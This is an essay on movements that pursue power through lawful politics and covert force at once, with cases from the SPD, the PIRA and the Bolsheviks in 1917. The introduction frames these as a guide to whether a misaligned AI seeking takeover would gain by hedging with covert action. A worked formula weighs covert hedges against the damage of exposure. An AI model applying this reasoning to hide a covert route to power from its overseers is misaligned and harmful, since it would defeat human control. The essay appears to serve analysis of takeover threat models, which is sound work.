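# Strategies that combine legal politics with force or subversion, and what they imply for hedging by an AI

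## What a multi-track strategy is and when a second route helps

In a multi-track strategy, one movement or actor pursues power through lawful politics and through force or subversion at the same time. Very different movements have tried it. In 1917 the Bolsheviks competed for seats in Russia's workers' and soldiers' councils while preparing an armed seizure of the capital. In the decade after its failed putsch of 1923, the Nazi party contested elections while its paramilitaries fought in the streets. From 1981 Irish republicans ran candidates for parliament while the Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA) continued bombing. In Indonesia in 1965, in Colombia from the 1980s and in South Africa in the 1960s, the existence of an armed or hidden organisation led to harm for people who worked openly.

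A second route is attractive because it may still succeed if the first fails. But the routes are seldom independent, so whether a second one helps depends largely on how it affects the first. Violence can frighten a government into concessions or give it an excuse to ban the party. A seat in parliament can protect a conspirator, but the conspiracy can also lose the party that seat.

AI safety researchers face a version of the same question. Would a misaligned AI seeking takeover do better to combine lawful influence with covert action, or would the covert action put its lawful influence at risk? A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers and users intended, and takeover means that an AI, or a set of AIs, gains control that humans can no longer reverse. The vocabulary for this question comes from the study of human movements.

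### The two tracks

The legal track of a strategy works through elections, parliaments, recognised councils, courts, negotiation or lawful business. The armed or covert track works through violence, the threat of violence, or secret action that the authorities would stop if they knew about it. A covert track can therefore be entirely peaceful, as with a hidden printing press that the police would close down if they found it.

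The Communist International (1920), the Moscow-led federation of communist parties, was unusually explicit in requiring its members to combine legal and illegal work. Parties that wished to join had to create "a parallel illegal apparatus" everywhere, including in countries where the party was lawful. Another condition placed each party's members of parliament under its Central Committee and required them to subordinate all their activity to revolutionary propaganda. The two tracks formed a single strategy because one leadership would direct both the deputies and the secret apparatus.

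The law sets the boundary between the tracks, so a government can move it even if the movement does nothing differently. In October 1878 the German Reichstag's *Anti-Socialist Law* banned the associations, meetings and newspapers of the Social Democratic Party (SPD) but left the party's deputies in parliament. Members who kept spreading the socialist message through clandestine presses and recreational clubs were now running a covert track, although they had hurt nobody. Until the law lapsed in September 1890, the SPD pursued the mildest kind of multi-track strategy, with elected deputies working openly alongside an underground network.

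### What falls outside the term

Many armed groups end up in parliament without ever having combined violence with electoral politics. In *Using violence, seeking votes*, the political scientist Matanock built a dataset that separates groups that combined the two from those that didn't. "Violent" participation means that an active militant group competes in elections against the government with no peace agreement in place, as the PIRA did through its political wing, Sinn Féin. "Peaceful" participation follows an agreement, such as the one Nepal's Maoists signed in 2006 before standing for election in 2008 and 2013. In "won" participation, a group defeats the government and then holds elections, as the Sandinistas did in Nicaragua in 1984. Of these three examples, only the PIRA's is a multi-track strategy, because the Maoists and Sandinistas changed methods over time rather than pursuing both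 at once.

Ceasefires are hard to classify. Matanock counts taking part in an election under a ceasefire, but without a peace agreement, as violent participation, though she leaves other researchers free to recode it. Her classification makes sense for studying multi-track strategies, because a group that has stopped shooting but kept its weapons can still threaten to use them.

A radical flank is a more extreme group beside a moderate movement, whose actions may help or harm it. Chenoweth and Schock (2017), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, note that scholars have called groups radical for their methods, for the extent of the change they want, or for their rhetoric and refusal to compromise. They narrow the idea to the violent flank, an armed challenge that runs at the same time as an otherwise unarmed campaign, and record whether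 it grew from inside the movement or stood outside it. An armed group outside the movement has its own leaders, so the moderates have not chosen a multi-track strategy. An armed segment inside the movement is a radical flank unless the people who direct the lawful work also direct the violence, in which case it is part of a multi-track strategy.

The difference matters because moderates with separate leadership can honestly distance themselves from radicals. Chenoweth and Schock cite research on the Texas women's movement in which moderate factions gained a hearing from political elites by doing so publicly. A leadership that runs both tracks can only pretend to do this, and it risks being exposed. But it can decide when the violence starts and stops, which moderates alongside an independent radical flank cannot. Findings about radical flanks therefore apply only partly to multi-track strategies.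 This includes the conclusion in Chenoweth's *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023) that organised armed violence appears to lower the chances of success for otherwise nonviolent movements.

A lawful party can also be punished for violence by a fringe it does not control, or by people with no connection to it. The SPD was in this position before the ban. Two men tried to kill Kaiser Wilhelm I in May and June 1878, and the second, Karl Nobiling, wounded him badly. Nobody established Nobiling's motives. According to an editor's note in *Socialist Leader August Bebel Condemns Anti-Socialist Legislation*, advocates of the anti-socialist law used "phantom evidence" to tie him to the SPD. Chancellor Bismarck blamed the party, though he knew it was not responsible, then called new elections and got his law from a more conservative house.

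Outsiders often cannot tell these situations apart while they are happening, and some classifications that look obvious in history books were guesses at the time. *What Happens When Armed Groups Endorse Politicians?* (Matanock 2020) describes the evidence for a covert tie between politicians and an armed group as a clear pattern in the group's behaviour, a widespread belief that the tie exists, or proof of coordination that emerges only after the election.

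### Whose candidates, and how openly

Matanock and Staniland (2018), in *How and Why Armed Groups Participate in Elections*, classify armed groups' participation in elections along two dimensions, which Staniland defines in *New working paper with Matanock*. Directness is whether the group runs its own candidates, and openness is whether it makes official public statements of its electoral positions. Combining the two dimensions gives four strategies. The news outlet ThePrint gives examples of each from the study in *How 'armed gangs' have tried to influence elections*.

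A group that acts directly and openly becomes an armed political party. The Muttahida Qaumi Movement in Pakistan grew out of a student organisation formed in the violent campus politics of the late 1970s, and from 1987 it ran in elections to gain influence against local rivals. If a group acts directly but covertly, it controls a party while claiming to be separate from it. The PIRA did this with Sinn Féin, and the Basque separatist group ETA did it with Batasuna. Both armed groups deliberately kept their relationship with the politicians ambiguous.

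Indirect strategies work through parties that the group does not control, and they can be open or covert. In Pakistan's 2013 general election, the Pakistani Taliban openly attacked three parties that stood in the way of their Islamist programme and warned people to stay away from those parties' rallies, without necessarily helping the parties' mainstream rivals. In Sri Lanka in 1989, the Tamil Tigers acted covertly, tacitly supporting candidates linked to another Tamil organisation, the Eelam Revolutionary Organisation of Students. Non-participation is separate from all four strategies and means that a group either ignores elections or attacks every party and politician as part of a war on the whole system.

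Matanock and Staniland argue that a group's choice depends on its power, the popular support it expects and how ready the government is to tolerate or repress it. According to ThePrint's summary, groups that expect to do well at the polls run their own candidates. If the government moves to ban them, they get around it by forming formally separate parties. Groups that expect to do badly back or attack other parties.

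Not all of this is multi-track strategy in the sense defined above. The Pakistani Taliban of 2013 tried to tilt an election, but they had no lawful route to power of their own. The two direct strategies fit the definition, and an indirect strategy fits only when the armed group is using the favoured party to seek power itself. The typology also covers only elections, so it leaves out movements whose legal track runs through workers' councils or the courts. A later scheme by Andres Uribe, which Owens reports in *Armed Groups and Democratic Processes*, sorts groups by what they do to the political process. Some co-opt it, by rewarding officials and voters ("corruption") or by threatening them ("capture"), and others attack it outright. This scheme includes groups that have no party but can still steer lawmakers by fear, which a focus on candidates can miss.

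Sinn Féin's link to an armed group is hard to classify as open or covert. Matanock's dataset counts only parties with an announced link to an armed group or a "clearly designated political wing", and it includes Sinn Féin, but the joint typology lists the party as a covert case. Both codings are defensible, because many people believed in the connection while the leaders denied it. The ambiguity matters for exposure, which is when opponents or the public learn of a hidden track, or of the link between an open party and an armed group. An openly armed party faces the consequences of its violence from the start, while a party with a well-kept secret faces none until the secret comes out, and then perhaps all of them at once. Proof changes less when many people already suspect the link, as they did with Sinn Féin.

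### Four links between the tracks

Legal cover is protection or authority that the armed or covert track gets from the legal one. Germany's socialist deputies had some of this protection after 1878. The Anti-Socialist Law allowed the police, in districts under special measures, to expel people they regarded as dangerous. A clarification of May 1880 exempted members of the Reichstag and other legislatures while they stayed at the seat of their assembly during its session. A socialist deputy could therefore remain in Berlin when the police could send an ordinary organiser away. Elections also gave the party a public platform that it had lost everywhere else. More powerful offices provide more cover, and Matanock observes that an incumbent who controls the police or the courts can soften the legal punishment for instigating violence.

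Pressure is the effect that violence, or the threat of it, has on what opponents concede to the legal track. Chenoweth and Schock collect several accounts of how it might work. Radicals may make moderates look less threatening by comparison, or create a crisis that the authorities settle by dealing with the moderates. On one reading, employers in the United States agreed to discuss collective bargaining and the eight-hour day only after more radical socialist labour organisations had mobilised. Armed groups can also help the legal track without winning concessions from opponents, because their members and sympathisers vote and they can frighten other people into staying at home.

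A hedge is a second route that a movement maintains in case the first fails. It is useful as a backup even if it doesn't improve the lawful campaign and goes unused most of the time.

Cross-track damage is the loss that violence, failure or exposure on one track causes to the other. Chenoweth and Schock list four ways violence can cause this damage. It may reduce participation in the lawful campaign, discredit all the regime's opponents, drive away outside supporters, and provoke the authorities into repressing everyone in opposition, peaceful or not.

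The last two rest on an idea from the study of civil resistance called backfire, in which a government's violent repression of unarmed people wins support for its challengers. Armed action weakens this effect because the public more readily accepts repression of armed insurgents. Some states have planted provocateurs to start violence for this reason. The movement then suffers the repression without gaining the sympathy it might otherwise have brought.

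The size of the damage depends heavily on the opponent. *Armed Groups and Militarized Elections* (Staniland 2015) argues that governments assign armed groups different political roles according to the groups' ideology and electoral usefulness, with results ranging from incorporation to violent conflict. The same militia might get its party into a coalition under one government and banned under the next.

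### Why a hedge is not a complement

*Fighting and Voting* (Dunning 2011) introduces a special issue that uses two terms from economics to describe how violence relates to elections. Fighting and voting are strategic substitutes if actors choose between submitting to the ballot box and trying to impose their will by force. They are strategic complements if each makes the other more effective. For example, a party can use violence to bolster its electoral aims, and a movement can use election returns, which show where its supporters live, to help its armed campaign. A movement that hedges treats force and votes as substitutes but keeps both available because it does not know which it will need.

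One way to tell the two motives apart is to consider how the value of the second route changes with the prospects of the legal one. If the government closes the legal track for good, a hedge becomes more valuable because it is now the movement's main route, while a bombing campaign meant only to win concessions for negotiators loses its purpose because there are no more negotiations. If the party's electoral prospects improve, a hedge loses value because the party is less likely to need it, but violence that wins votes or concessions may be worth as much as before or more.

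The motives also differ in how much secrecy they need. Pressure works only if opponents know of the threat, even if they cannot prove who controls it, whereas a hedge works best when nobody suspects it exists. A movement that wants both from the same organisation has to advertise its strength while hiding its plans, which is possible but difficult.

Real organisations mix these motives. The Communist International justified the illegal apparatus on the ground that communists "can have no confidence in bourgeois laws", which is a hedge against losing legality. It also said the apparatus should help the party "at the decisive moment", so the open party and the secret organisation would act together too. Which motive prevails may depend on what the conflict is about. Matanock's *What We Know about Militant Groups as Political Parties* reports that cross-national studies have found voting and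 violence especially likely to be complements in territorial conflicts. Good Authority's *Reexamining ballots and bullets* points out that groups using violence to win elections respond to very different incentives from groups that want to overthrow democracy. If a government offers fairer elections, an unpopular group plotting to overthrow democracy still has no reason to disband.

### A worked example

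Simple arithmetic shows how much damage a hedge can do before it stops being worth having. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study.

Suppose that a party relying on lawful politics alone gains power with chance L = 0.30. It considers adding a secret plan for a coup. The coup succeeds with chance S = 0.20. With chance E = 0.50 it comes to light and fails. In the remaining 0.30 of cases it fails and nobody notices, so the legal route keeps its full chance. Exposure removes a share D of the legal route's chance. At D = 0 the voters and the courts shrug, and at D = 1 the party has no lawful prospects left. The chance of gaining power by one route or the other is then

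Total = S + (1 − S − E)L + E·L(1 − D).

The first term is the chance that the coup succeeds. The second is the chance that the coup fails unnoticed and the party then succeeds through lawful politics, and the third is the chance that it succeeds through lawful politics even though the coup was exposed. At D = 0 the sum is 0.20 + 0.09 + 0.15, or 44%, much better than the 30% chance the party would have had if it had never planned a coup. At D = 1 the third term is zero and the total is 29%, slightly below that 30%.

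Subtracting L from the total isolates what the coup adds:

Change = S(1 − L) − E·L·D.

The gain, S(1 − L), includes only successful coups where lawful politics would have failed. The loss, E·L·D, arises only where the party would have won lawfully but exposure prevented it. The second route helps if the gain exceeds the loss, so D must be below S(1 − L)/(E·L). Here the limit is 0.14/0.15, or about 0.93, which shows that a party with poor lawful prospects can lose nearly all of them to exposure and still have a better overall chance of winning than through lawful politics alone.

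A party with good lawful prospects puts more at risk by adding a covert route. If L is 0.60 and everything else stays the same, the limit on D falls to 0.27. If exposure would destroy the legal route entirely, this party's chance of success falls from 60% to 38%. The coup is as likely to succeed as before, but the party needs it less often and has twice as much to lose.

So far the coup plan is purely a hedge. Suppose the party also has a visible armed wing whose threats extract concessions, and this pressure raises L from 0.30 to 0.40. The total at D = 1 becomes 0.20 + 0.12, or 32%, so the party does better than its original 30% even if exposure completely destroys the legal route. Violence can just as easily lower L, because voters dislike it whether or not any plot is exposed. If it lowers L from 0.30 to 0.20, the party gains only when D is below 0.60.

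| Effect on the legal route | Legal route alone | Both routes, D = 0 | Both routes, D = 1 | Second route pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, L = 0.30 | 30% | 44% | 29% | D is below 0.93 |
| None, L = 0.60 | 60% | 68% | 38% | D is below 0.27 |
| Pressure raises L from 0.30 to 0.40 | 30% | 52% | 32% | always |
| Violence lowers L from 0.30 to 0.20 | 30% | 36% | 26% | D is below 0.60 |

Better secrecy can make up for a less forgiving public. The party can disregard D if the chance of exposure is below 0.47 when L is 0.30, or below 0.13 when L is 0.60.

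The formula mainly shows which quantities matter, and it leaves out a lot. It treats all failures alike, so a party that loses an election and can stand again in four years scores the same as one whose members are in prison or dead. Under the Anti-Socialist Law, the courts sentenced about 1,500 people to a total of more than 800 years in prison, and some later movements fared worse than the SPD. A leadership that cares about surviving or trying again should want a covert route to raise its chance of success by much more than a percentage point or two.

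The example also leaves out timing. It has one coup and one moment of exposure, whereas a real underground organisation risks discovery every year it exists. If that risk is one in ten each year, discovery within seven years is more likely than not. A movement that builds its hedge long before it knows whether lawful politics will fail accepts years of risk for something it may never use. Exposure may do little harm, though, if it comes after the party has taken office.

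The formula also combines all opponents into a single D. A party's armed wing may frighten the cabinet into bargaining but give the army grounds for a massacre, and voters may react differently from both. D can also be negative. Bebel told the Reichstag in 1878 that some capable comrades hoped the Anti-Socialist Law would pass because it would bring the party thousands of new supporters. The shared memory of repression did strengthen the Social Democrats' solidarity, and historians count the campaign against them among Bismarck's worst miscalculations.

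The arithmetic also assumes that the coup's success is independent of whether the party would have won lawfully, but Chacón and colleagues suggest in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that the strength that wins a group votes may also win it battles. If the coup could succeed only where the party would have won the election anyway, the hedge would add nothing, and the total at D = 0 would be 30% instead of 44%. If it could succeed only where the party would have lost, the total would be 50%. Popular support pushes the total towards 30%, since a party that cannot attract voters will usually struggle to recruit fighters. A plot by a few well-placed officers depends less on popularity than a guerrilla war does, so it is a better hedge for a party that expects to lose.

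## Legal cover for an armed seizure: the Bolsheviks in 1917

By the time the Bolsheviks, the revolutionary socialist party led by Vladimir Lenin, seized power in the Russian capital in October 1917, most of the city's soldiers had stopped obeying the government. This was largely because the party held a majority in an elected council, so its armed seizure depended on its legal politics. In July, before the party had that majority, its supporters had taken up arms and nearly ruined the party.

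Dates here use the Julian calendar, which Russia still followed in 1917. It ran thirteen days behind the Gregorian calendar used in western Europe, so 25 October, the date of the seizure, was 7 November there.

### Two authorities in one capital

In February 1917, strikes and a mutiny in the Petrograd garrison brought down Tsar Nicholas II, and two bodies replaced him. Members of the Duma, Russia's parliament with limited powers, formed a Provisional Government, which was to hold office until an elected Constituent Assembly settled the country's political system. Socialists formed the Petrograd Soviet, a council to which factories and army units elected delegates.

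Historians call this division of authority dual power. In the standard account, set out in Siobhan Peeling's *Dual Power* (1914-1918-online, 2014), the government had formal authority and responsibility for running the country, while the Soviet controlled the troops, the railways and the telegraph. Under the Soviet's Order No. 1, soldiers were to elect committees, put weapons under the committees' control, and obey the government's military orders only where they did not conflict with the Soviet's. Alexander Rabinowitch's *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* describes an early test of the order. In April General Lavr Kornilov, then the district commander, ordered protesting regiments back to barracks. They ignored him but went back when the Soviet's executive committee told them to.

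The Soviet had also made the government promise that regiments that had joined the revolution would not be disarmed or sent to the front. The soldiers treated every later attempt to move them as a breach of that promise.

Dual power gave a party that wanted to overthrow the government a second source of legality. Soldiers regarded the Soviet's orders as binding, and any socialist party could win seats in it. A party that won a majority could direct troops against the government, and the troops would think they were obeying the proper authority, not mutinying. No statute supported this, and the agreement between the Soviet and the government did not address the Soviet's legal status. In *The History of the Russian Revolution*, Leon Trotsky, who helped lead the October seizure, calls such a double sovereignty "not a constitutional, but a revolutionary fact", and he thought it was bound to end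 in civil war.

The two sides of dual power overlapped. Alexander Kerensky, who became prime minister in July, had earlier been vice-chairman of the Soviet and minister of justice at the same time, and other Soviet leaders joined the cabinet after April. In some provinces the two sets of institutions worked closely together until the Bolsheviks took over. The division was sharp mainly in Petrograd, where the Bolsheviks would use it.

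Until September two moderate socialist parties, the Mensheviks and the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), led the Soviet but refused to govern through it. Many Mensheviks believed that socialism had to follow a long period of capitalism and democracy, and Soviet leaders feared civil war. From April Lenin used the slogan "All Power to the Soviets". He was calling for a popular institution to take power while his own party was still a minority within it, and many people who would not have followed the Bolsheviks alone could support that demand.

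### July: armed support for a Soviet that did not want it

The Bolsheviks meanwhile built a following in the barracks. Their Military Organization, a semi-autonomous branch for soldiers, set up cells in battalions and even companies. By mid-May it had well over a thousand members in Petrograd and distributed 50,000 copies of its newspaper, half of them in the garrison. Much of this work was open, including a soldiers' club and rallies that drew thousands, but its leaders mainly wanted to gather the armed force they would need to overthrow the government.

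The party's success in the barracks tied it to some of the most impatient men in the city. In June Lenin urged patience because he expected people in the provinces and soldiers at the front to oppose a rising in the capital. But leaders of the Military Organization feared losing their followers to the anarchists, and Rabinowitch finds evidence that these leaders began planning their own rising on 22 June.

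On 3 July the First Machine Gun Regiment, which had orders to send men and guns to the front, led armed soldiers and workers into the streets. They meant to bring down the government and force the Soviet to take power. Members of the Bolsheviks' Military Organization helped start the uprising, and the party's Central Committee agreed to lead it only late and reluctantly. The party's leaders did not control their armed supporters well enough to decide when the violence started.

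At the height of the July Days, almost no garrison troops would defend the government. But several regiments that had been among the first to rebel in February stayed in their barracks, and some units that did take to the streets went home within hours. The government then released evidence that it said showed Lenin was a German agent, and news arrived that loyal troops were coming from the front. Regiments that had been neutral then came to the government's aid.

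The lawful side of the party suffered along with the armed side. Lenin went into hiding, the police jailed many leading Bolsheviks, and the party's rapid growth in popular support stopped. The authorities banned the Military Organization's newspaper and arrested so many of its junior leaders that Rabinowitch compares the list of prisoners to a "Who's Who". Kerensky approved a plan to disband the most Bolshevik regiments and remove 100,000 unreliable men from the garrison. According to an account quoted by the Trotskyist writer Tony Cliff, the new government's forces disarmed the workers' militia, the Red Guard, in the working-class districts.

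Opponents called the July rising a failed coup by Lenin, while Soviet historians called it a popular outburst that his party tried to restrain. Rabinowitch began his career inclined to the first view, which he had absorbed from the Russian émigrés around his family, but gave it up after reading the party's own minutes and newspapers. In the preface to *The Bolsheviks Survive* (University of Pittsburgh Press, 2026), he concludes that the rising expressed real popular frustration, and that radicals in the Military Organization and the party's city committee encouraged it against the wishes of most of the Central Committee. The party still suffered for it, because its agitation had helped prepare the rising and its enemies had no reason to distinguish the Central Committee from the Military Organization.

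The government did not fully suppress the Bolsheviks after July. It never put those it had arrested on trial, and it withheld the persuasive evidence of their role in July. The top leaders of the Military Organization escaped arrest, and their newspaper soon reappeared under another title. The army only partly purged the garrison because field commanders did not want mutinous soldiers as replacements. The government also kept fighting an unpopular war, which left the Bolsheviks as the only major party that had not supported it.

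### Kornilov and the majority

Lenin gave up on the soviets after the July Days. From hiding he called for a new slogan, "All Power to the Working Class led by its Revolutionary Party", and for an independent armed rising as soon as one was feasible. Many Petrograd Bolsheviks resisted because they knew how attached workers and soldiers remained to the soviets (Rabinowitch, 2010). A party congress that summer withdrew the old slogan after fierce debate but told members to keep working inside the soviets. If the party had followed Lenin completely, it would have abandoned the institution that later brought it to power.

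In late August Kornilov, by then commander-in-chief of the army, tried to impose a military dictatorship. Kerensky had negotiated with him about restoring discipline, and soldiers knew it. To stop Kornilov, the government and the Soviet had to free imprisoned Bolsheviks and let Bolshevik supporters in the garrison and factories have weapons. Bolsheviks in the Soviet helped organise the defence, and the coup collapsed.

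The party had already recovered much of the garrison support it had lost in July, and the Kornilov affair brought a new surge. Bolshevik warnings about counter-revolution now looked correct, and the party's armed supporters looked like defenders of the revolution. Officers lost what authority they had left. The party quietly restored the slogan "All Power to the Soviets" and won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets. Trotsky, recently released from prison, became chairman of the Petrograd Soviet in September. Regiments that had helped put down the July rising now passed resolutions that the Bolsheviks had written.

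The soldiers' loyalty was narrower than those resolutions suggest. Few men in each regiment were politically active, and most cared mainly about staying away from the front. Any political loyalty they had was more to the Soviet than to the party that led it.

### Lenin against waiting

For a few days after Kornilov's defeat, Lenin thought a peaceful transition was possible if the Mensheviks and SRs formed a government answerable to the soviets. By mid-September he had changed his mind. In letters from Finland he told the Central Committee to surround the theatre where a national political conference was meeting, seize the telephone and telegraph exchanges, and arrest the government "without losing an instant". The committee kept only one copy of each letter and took steps to prevent any action in the streets.

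Lenin gave several reasons for seizing power quickly. He claimed that Kerensky was about to surrender Petrograd to the Germans, that the soviet elections showed majority support, and that the party's enemies were wavering. He also saw signs of mutiny in the German fleet and believed that a Russian revolution could survive only if more advanced countries followed. He called waiting for the national Congress of Soviets, due on 20 October, "a childish toying with formalities".

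On 10 October Lenin attended a secret meeting of the Central Committee, which voted ten to two to put an armed rising on the agenda. Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev voted against it. They expected a party-led assault on the government to end in disaster, and Kamenev wanted a broad socialist coalition. Little happened after the vote, because many Bolsheviks who shared Lenin's aim doubted his method.

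Reports from party organisers explain the doubt. On 15 October nineteen district representatives described the mood in their areas. Eight thought people were ready to fight, about six found the mood unclear, and five saw no desire to come out. Vladimir Nevskii of the Military Organization, made cautious by the July Days, warned that the party had not secured the railway workers' support and that peasants in several provinces had said they would withhold bread after a rising. He called the resolution of 10 October premature. The next day another organiser reported that one district would come out "at the summons of the Soviet, but not of the party".

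Trotsky concluded that the Soviet should act and the Congress should approve the result. In his *History* he divides the people the party counted on into three groups. One followed the Bolsheviks on any terms. A larger one, which included most of the soldiers, followed them so long as they acted through the soviets. A third followed the soviets even though the Bolsheviks dominated them. Only the first group was certain to answer a call from the party, while all three might answer a call from the Soviet.

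Trotsky wrote years later, while defending his record against Stalin's followers, and had good reason to make his own plan look wise. But the organisers' reports, made before anyone knew how the rising would end, support him on this point. He also conceded that Lenin's worry was reasonable. Acting through the Soviet meant working with people outside party discipline, and it was slow enough that the opportunity might pass.

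### The Military Revolutionary Committee

The government gave the Bolsheviks an occasion to act. In early October, with German forces advancing in the Baltic, Kerensky ordered much of the garrison to prepare for the front. Rabinowitch thinks Kerensky welcomed the German threat as an excuse to get unruly troops out of the capital. The soldiers thought so too, and regiment after regiment declared that it had no confidence in the government and would obey only the Soviet.

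The Menshevik Mark Broido proposed that the Soviet set up a committee to examine the city's defence, hoping that soldiers would trust its judgement and agree to go. The Bolshevik majority turned the proposal into the Military Revolutionary Committee (MRC). Its official purpose was to defend Petrograd from the Germans and the coming Congress from counter-revolution. Its members included anarchists and Left SRs, a radical group close to the Bolsheviks. The Bolsheviks chose a young Left SR as its first chairman to keep up its non-party appearance, but Trotsky and the leaders of the Military Organization controlled it.

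The MRC began work on 20 October, the day the Congress had been due to open. The soviets' national executive, which the moderates still led, had just postponed the Congress to the 25th. Without those five extra days, the MRC could hardly have secured the garrison before the delegates met.

The MRC used the time to replace the government's commissars in regiments and arms depots with its own, many of them Bolshevik officers just out of prison. On the 21st it demanded the right to approve all orders to the troops. When the district commander refused, the MRC got almost the whole garrison to agree that no order was valid unless the MRC had countersigned it. Soon afterwards, according to the socialist website Counterfire, speakers including Trotsky won over the soldiers of the Peter and Paul Fortress, which overlooked the Winter Palace, where the government sat. The Left SRs, who wanted no takeover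 before the Congress, went along because each step looked defensive.

"The attacking side is almost always interested in seeming on the defensive," Trotsky wrote of these days. Seeming defensive also left the government without a good response. The Military Revolutionary Committee (MRC) accused the government of plotting against the Congress of Soviets. Unless the government meant to give up without a fight, it had to prepare to defend itself, and its preparations then seemed to confirm the accusation. Kerensky could stay passive and lose the garrison, or act and appear to be attacking the soviets.

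He acted early on 24 October, sending forces to raid and close two Bolshevik newspapers. The MRC reopened them by force. Over the next day its detachments took the telephone exchange, the post office, the state bank, the railway stations and the main bridges. Lenin came out of hiding, and at his insistence the defensive operation became an open assault on the government before dawn on the 25th. The Congress opened that evening while the Winter Palace was still under siege, and at about two in the morning the attackers captured the palace and arrested the ministers. Trotsky estimates that hardly more than 25,000 to 30,000 people took part in the final operations.

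Most delegates had arrived at the Congress ready to vote for a socialist government drawn from several parties. Rabinowitch argues that Lenin insisted on striking before the Congress opened to prevent such a coalition. The assault destroyed the goodwill between the socialist parties, and even the Left SRs at first refused to join the new government, so the Congress approved an all-Bolshevik cabinet. Kamenev, who wanted to govern with the moderates, saw the break with them as damage to the legal track, but for Lenin it was a large part of the purpose. Neither Trotsky's plan nor Lenin's explains the outcome alone, since the Bolsheviks won the garrison through Trotsky's method and sole power through Lenin's timing.

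### How much did the cover matter?

Sergei Melgunov, a historian and moderate socialist who fought the Bolsheviks politically and left Russia in 1923, gave a different explanation of October. In *The Bolshevik Seizure of Power* (English edition 1972), he argued that the Bolsheviks, with generous German money, won largely because their rivals did not take the threat seriously and left the government poorly protected. On this account, October was a military operation against a weak defense, and the Soviet's authority explains little. Rabinowitch, reviewing the book, valued its evidence of confusion among the party's opponents but objected that it explains very little about why workers, soldiers and sailors wanted a soviet government.

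Rabinowitch gives most of the credit for the Bolsheviks' success to the legal cover and to the caution of leaders in Petrograd. He has often considered whether the Bolsheviks could have won in mid-September, when Lenin wanted to act, and has always concluded that they would have suffered a worse defeat than in July. According to Stalin, Lenin later admitted that his colleagues had been right to wait. Trotsky, however, thought the party could have taken and kept power from mid-September onward. Nobody can test this, but in September the government had not yet ordered the garrison to the front, so the party would have lacked the grievance that united the regiments in October.

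Rabinowitch and Melgunov agree more on the military facts than on how to explain them. Rabinowitch accepts that a few disciplined, well-armed units might have stopped the Bolsheviks. Melgunov attributes the absence of such units to a failure of vigilance. But a more vigilant Kerensky would still have needed soldiers willing to fight the Soviet, and his attempts to restore discipline had turned the soldiers against him. Rabinowitch's explanation is stronger because it covers both why the troops were missing and what happened without them.

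Some Soviet historians also dismissed the legal cover. Mikhail Pokrovsky joked that soldiers were no formalists and did not need a congress to overthrow Kerensky. He was right that few of them cared about procedure for its own sake, but they did care whose orders they were following. A regiment that would take up arms only for the Soviet could refuse the party without any theory of legality.

The legal cover also depended on the party's inability to enforce Lenin's wishes. Loose discipline had let the party's soldiers' branch stumble into the July rising. It also let the Central Committee ignore Lenin in September, and let Petrograd organisers say openly that their districts would not rise. Rabinowitch had expected to find that the party recovered from July by tightening its discipline, but he found the opposite.

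### Why disclosure did not stop the plan

The government had ample warning. Kamenev and Zinoviev circulated a memorandum within the party opposing the uprising, and on 18 October Kamenev nearly revealed the plan in the writer Maxim Gorky's newspaper *Novaia zhizn'*. Lenin began to fear that the moment had passed, but the Bolsheviks went ahead a week later. Exposure defeats a coup only if opponents can act on what they learn, a condition that the simple arithmetic of a covert hedge leaves out.

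In July the government had units at the front that would march on the capital, and enough of the garrison was neutral for an accusation of treason to turn it against the Bolsheviks. By October nearly all the regiments that had refused to follow the Bolsheviks in July had pledged support to the Soviet. The Cossacks and the front-line regiments brought in after July, which the government relied on most, declared themselves neutral or took the Soviet's side. Kerensky's commanders tried to use the anger of front-line soldiers, who wanted the garrison to take its turn in the trenches, but a meeting on 17 October produced no result. Nikolai Sukhanov, a socialist who chronicled the revolution, thought 500 good men could have captured the headquarters of the Military Revolutionary Committee on 23 October, but Trotsky replied that the government had nowhere to find them.

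The Soviet had also changed sides. Its moderate leaders opposed the July rising, and one of them, the cabinet minister Irakli Tsereteli, led the effort to treat the Bolsheviks as criminals. By October the Bolsheviks controlled the Soviet, so arresting the conspirators meant attacking the body that the soldiers obeyed. Control of the Soviet also helped Trotsky answer rumours of a rising. He said on 18 October that the Soviet was an elected institution and could not take a decision unknown to the workers and soldiers. This was true of the Soviet but misleading about the party, whose Central Committee had voted for a rising eight days earlier.

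The charge that Lenin worked for Germany gave wavering soldiers a reason to despise him in July. In October, soldiers learned from Kamenev's article that the Bolsheviks wanted to overthrow the government, but most of the garrison had already rejected that government, and many soldiers were more alarmed by what they took to be Kerensky's plot against the revolution.

Disclosure was still a risk, and the party survived it partly because its opponents happened to be weak. If Kamenev had written the same article before Kornilov's coup, the government might have found troops to use against the plotters and Soviet leaders willing to help.

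### The election the Bolsheviks lost

Throughout 1917 the Bolsheviks had presented soviet power as temporary, pending the Constituent Assembly. The new government also called itself provisional at first and said it would submit to the Assembly's will. Lenin wanted to postpone the Assembly election. According to Cliff, Lenin was alone among his colleagues in this and warned that holding the election could destroy the revolution.

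Voting began on 12 November. New World Encyclopedia's *Constituent Assembly (Russia)* reports that the SRs won 17.1 million votes and 380 seats, and the Bolsheviks 9.8 million votes and 168 seats. The Bolsheviks' share was a little under a quarter of the about 41.7 million votes cast. They had majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, which represented urban workers and soldiers, but most of the voters for the Assembly were peasants.

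Lenin responded in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, on 13 December with nineteen theses. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Constituent Assembly* summarises them. He argued that the ballot was undemocratic because it did not separate the Left SRs, who had supported the October Revolution, from the SRs who had opposed it. He also argued that a republic of soviets was a higher form of democracy than the Assembly. The first argument had some merit, since the party had split and voters could not choose between its two wings. But the second would have justified overriding the Assembly however people had voted.

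On 6 January 1918 the soviets' Central Executive Committee, now controlled by the Bolsheviks and their allies, took up a decree to dissolve the Assembly. Lenin (1918) wrote in the draft that what remained of the Assembly could only be "a screen" for counter-revolutionaries trying to overthrow soviet power. Two members voted against the decree and five abstained. The Bolsheviks thus used one elected institution to close another, much as they had used the Petrograd Soviet against the Provisional Government.

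## Violence as pressure on a legal bargain: the Nazi party, 1923–1934

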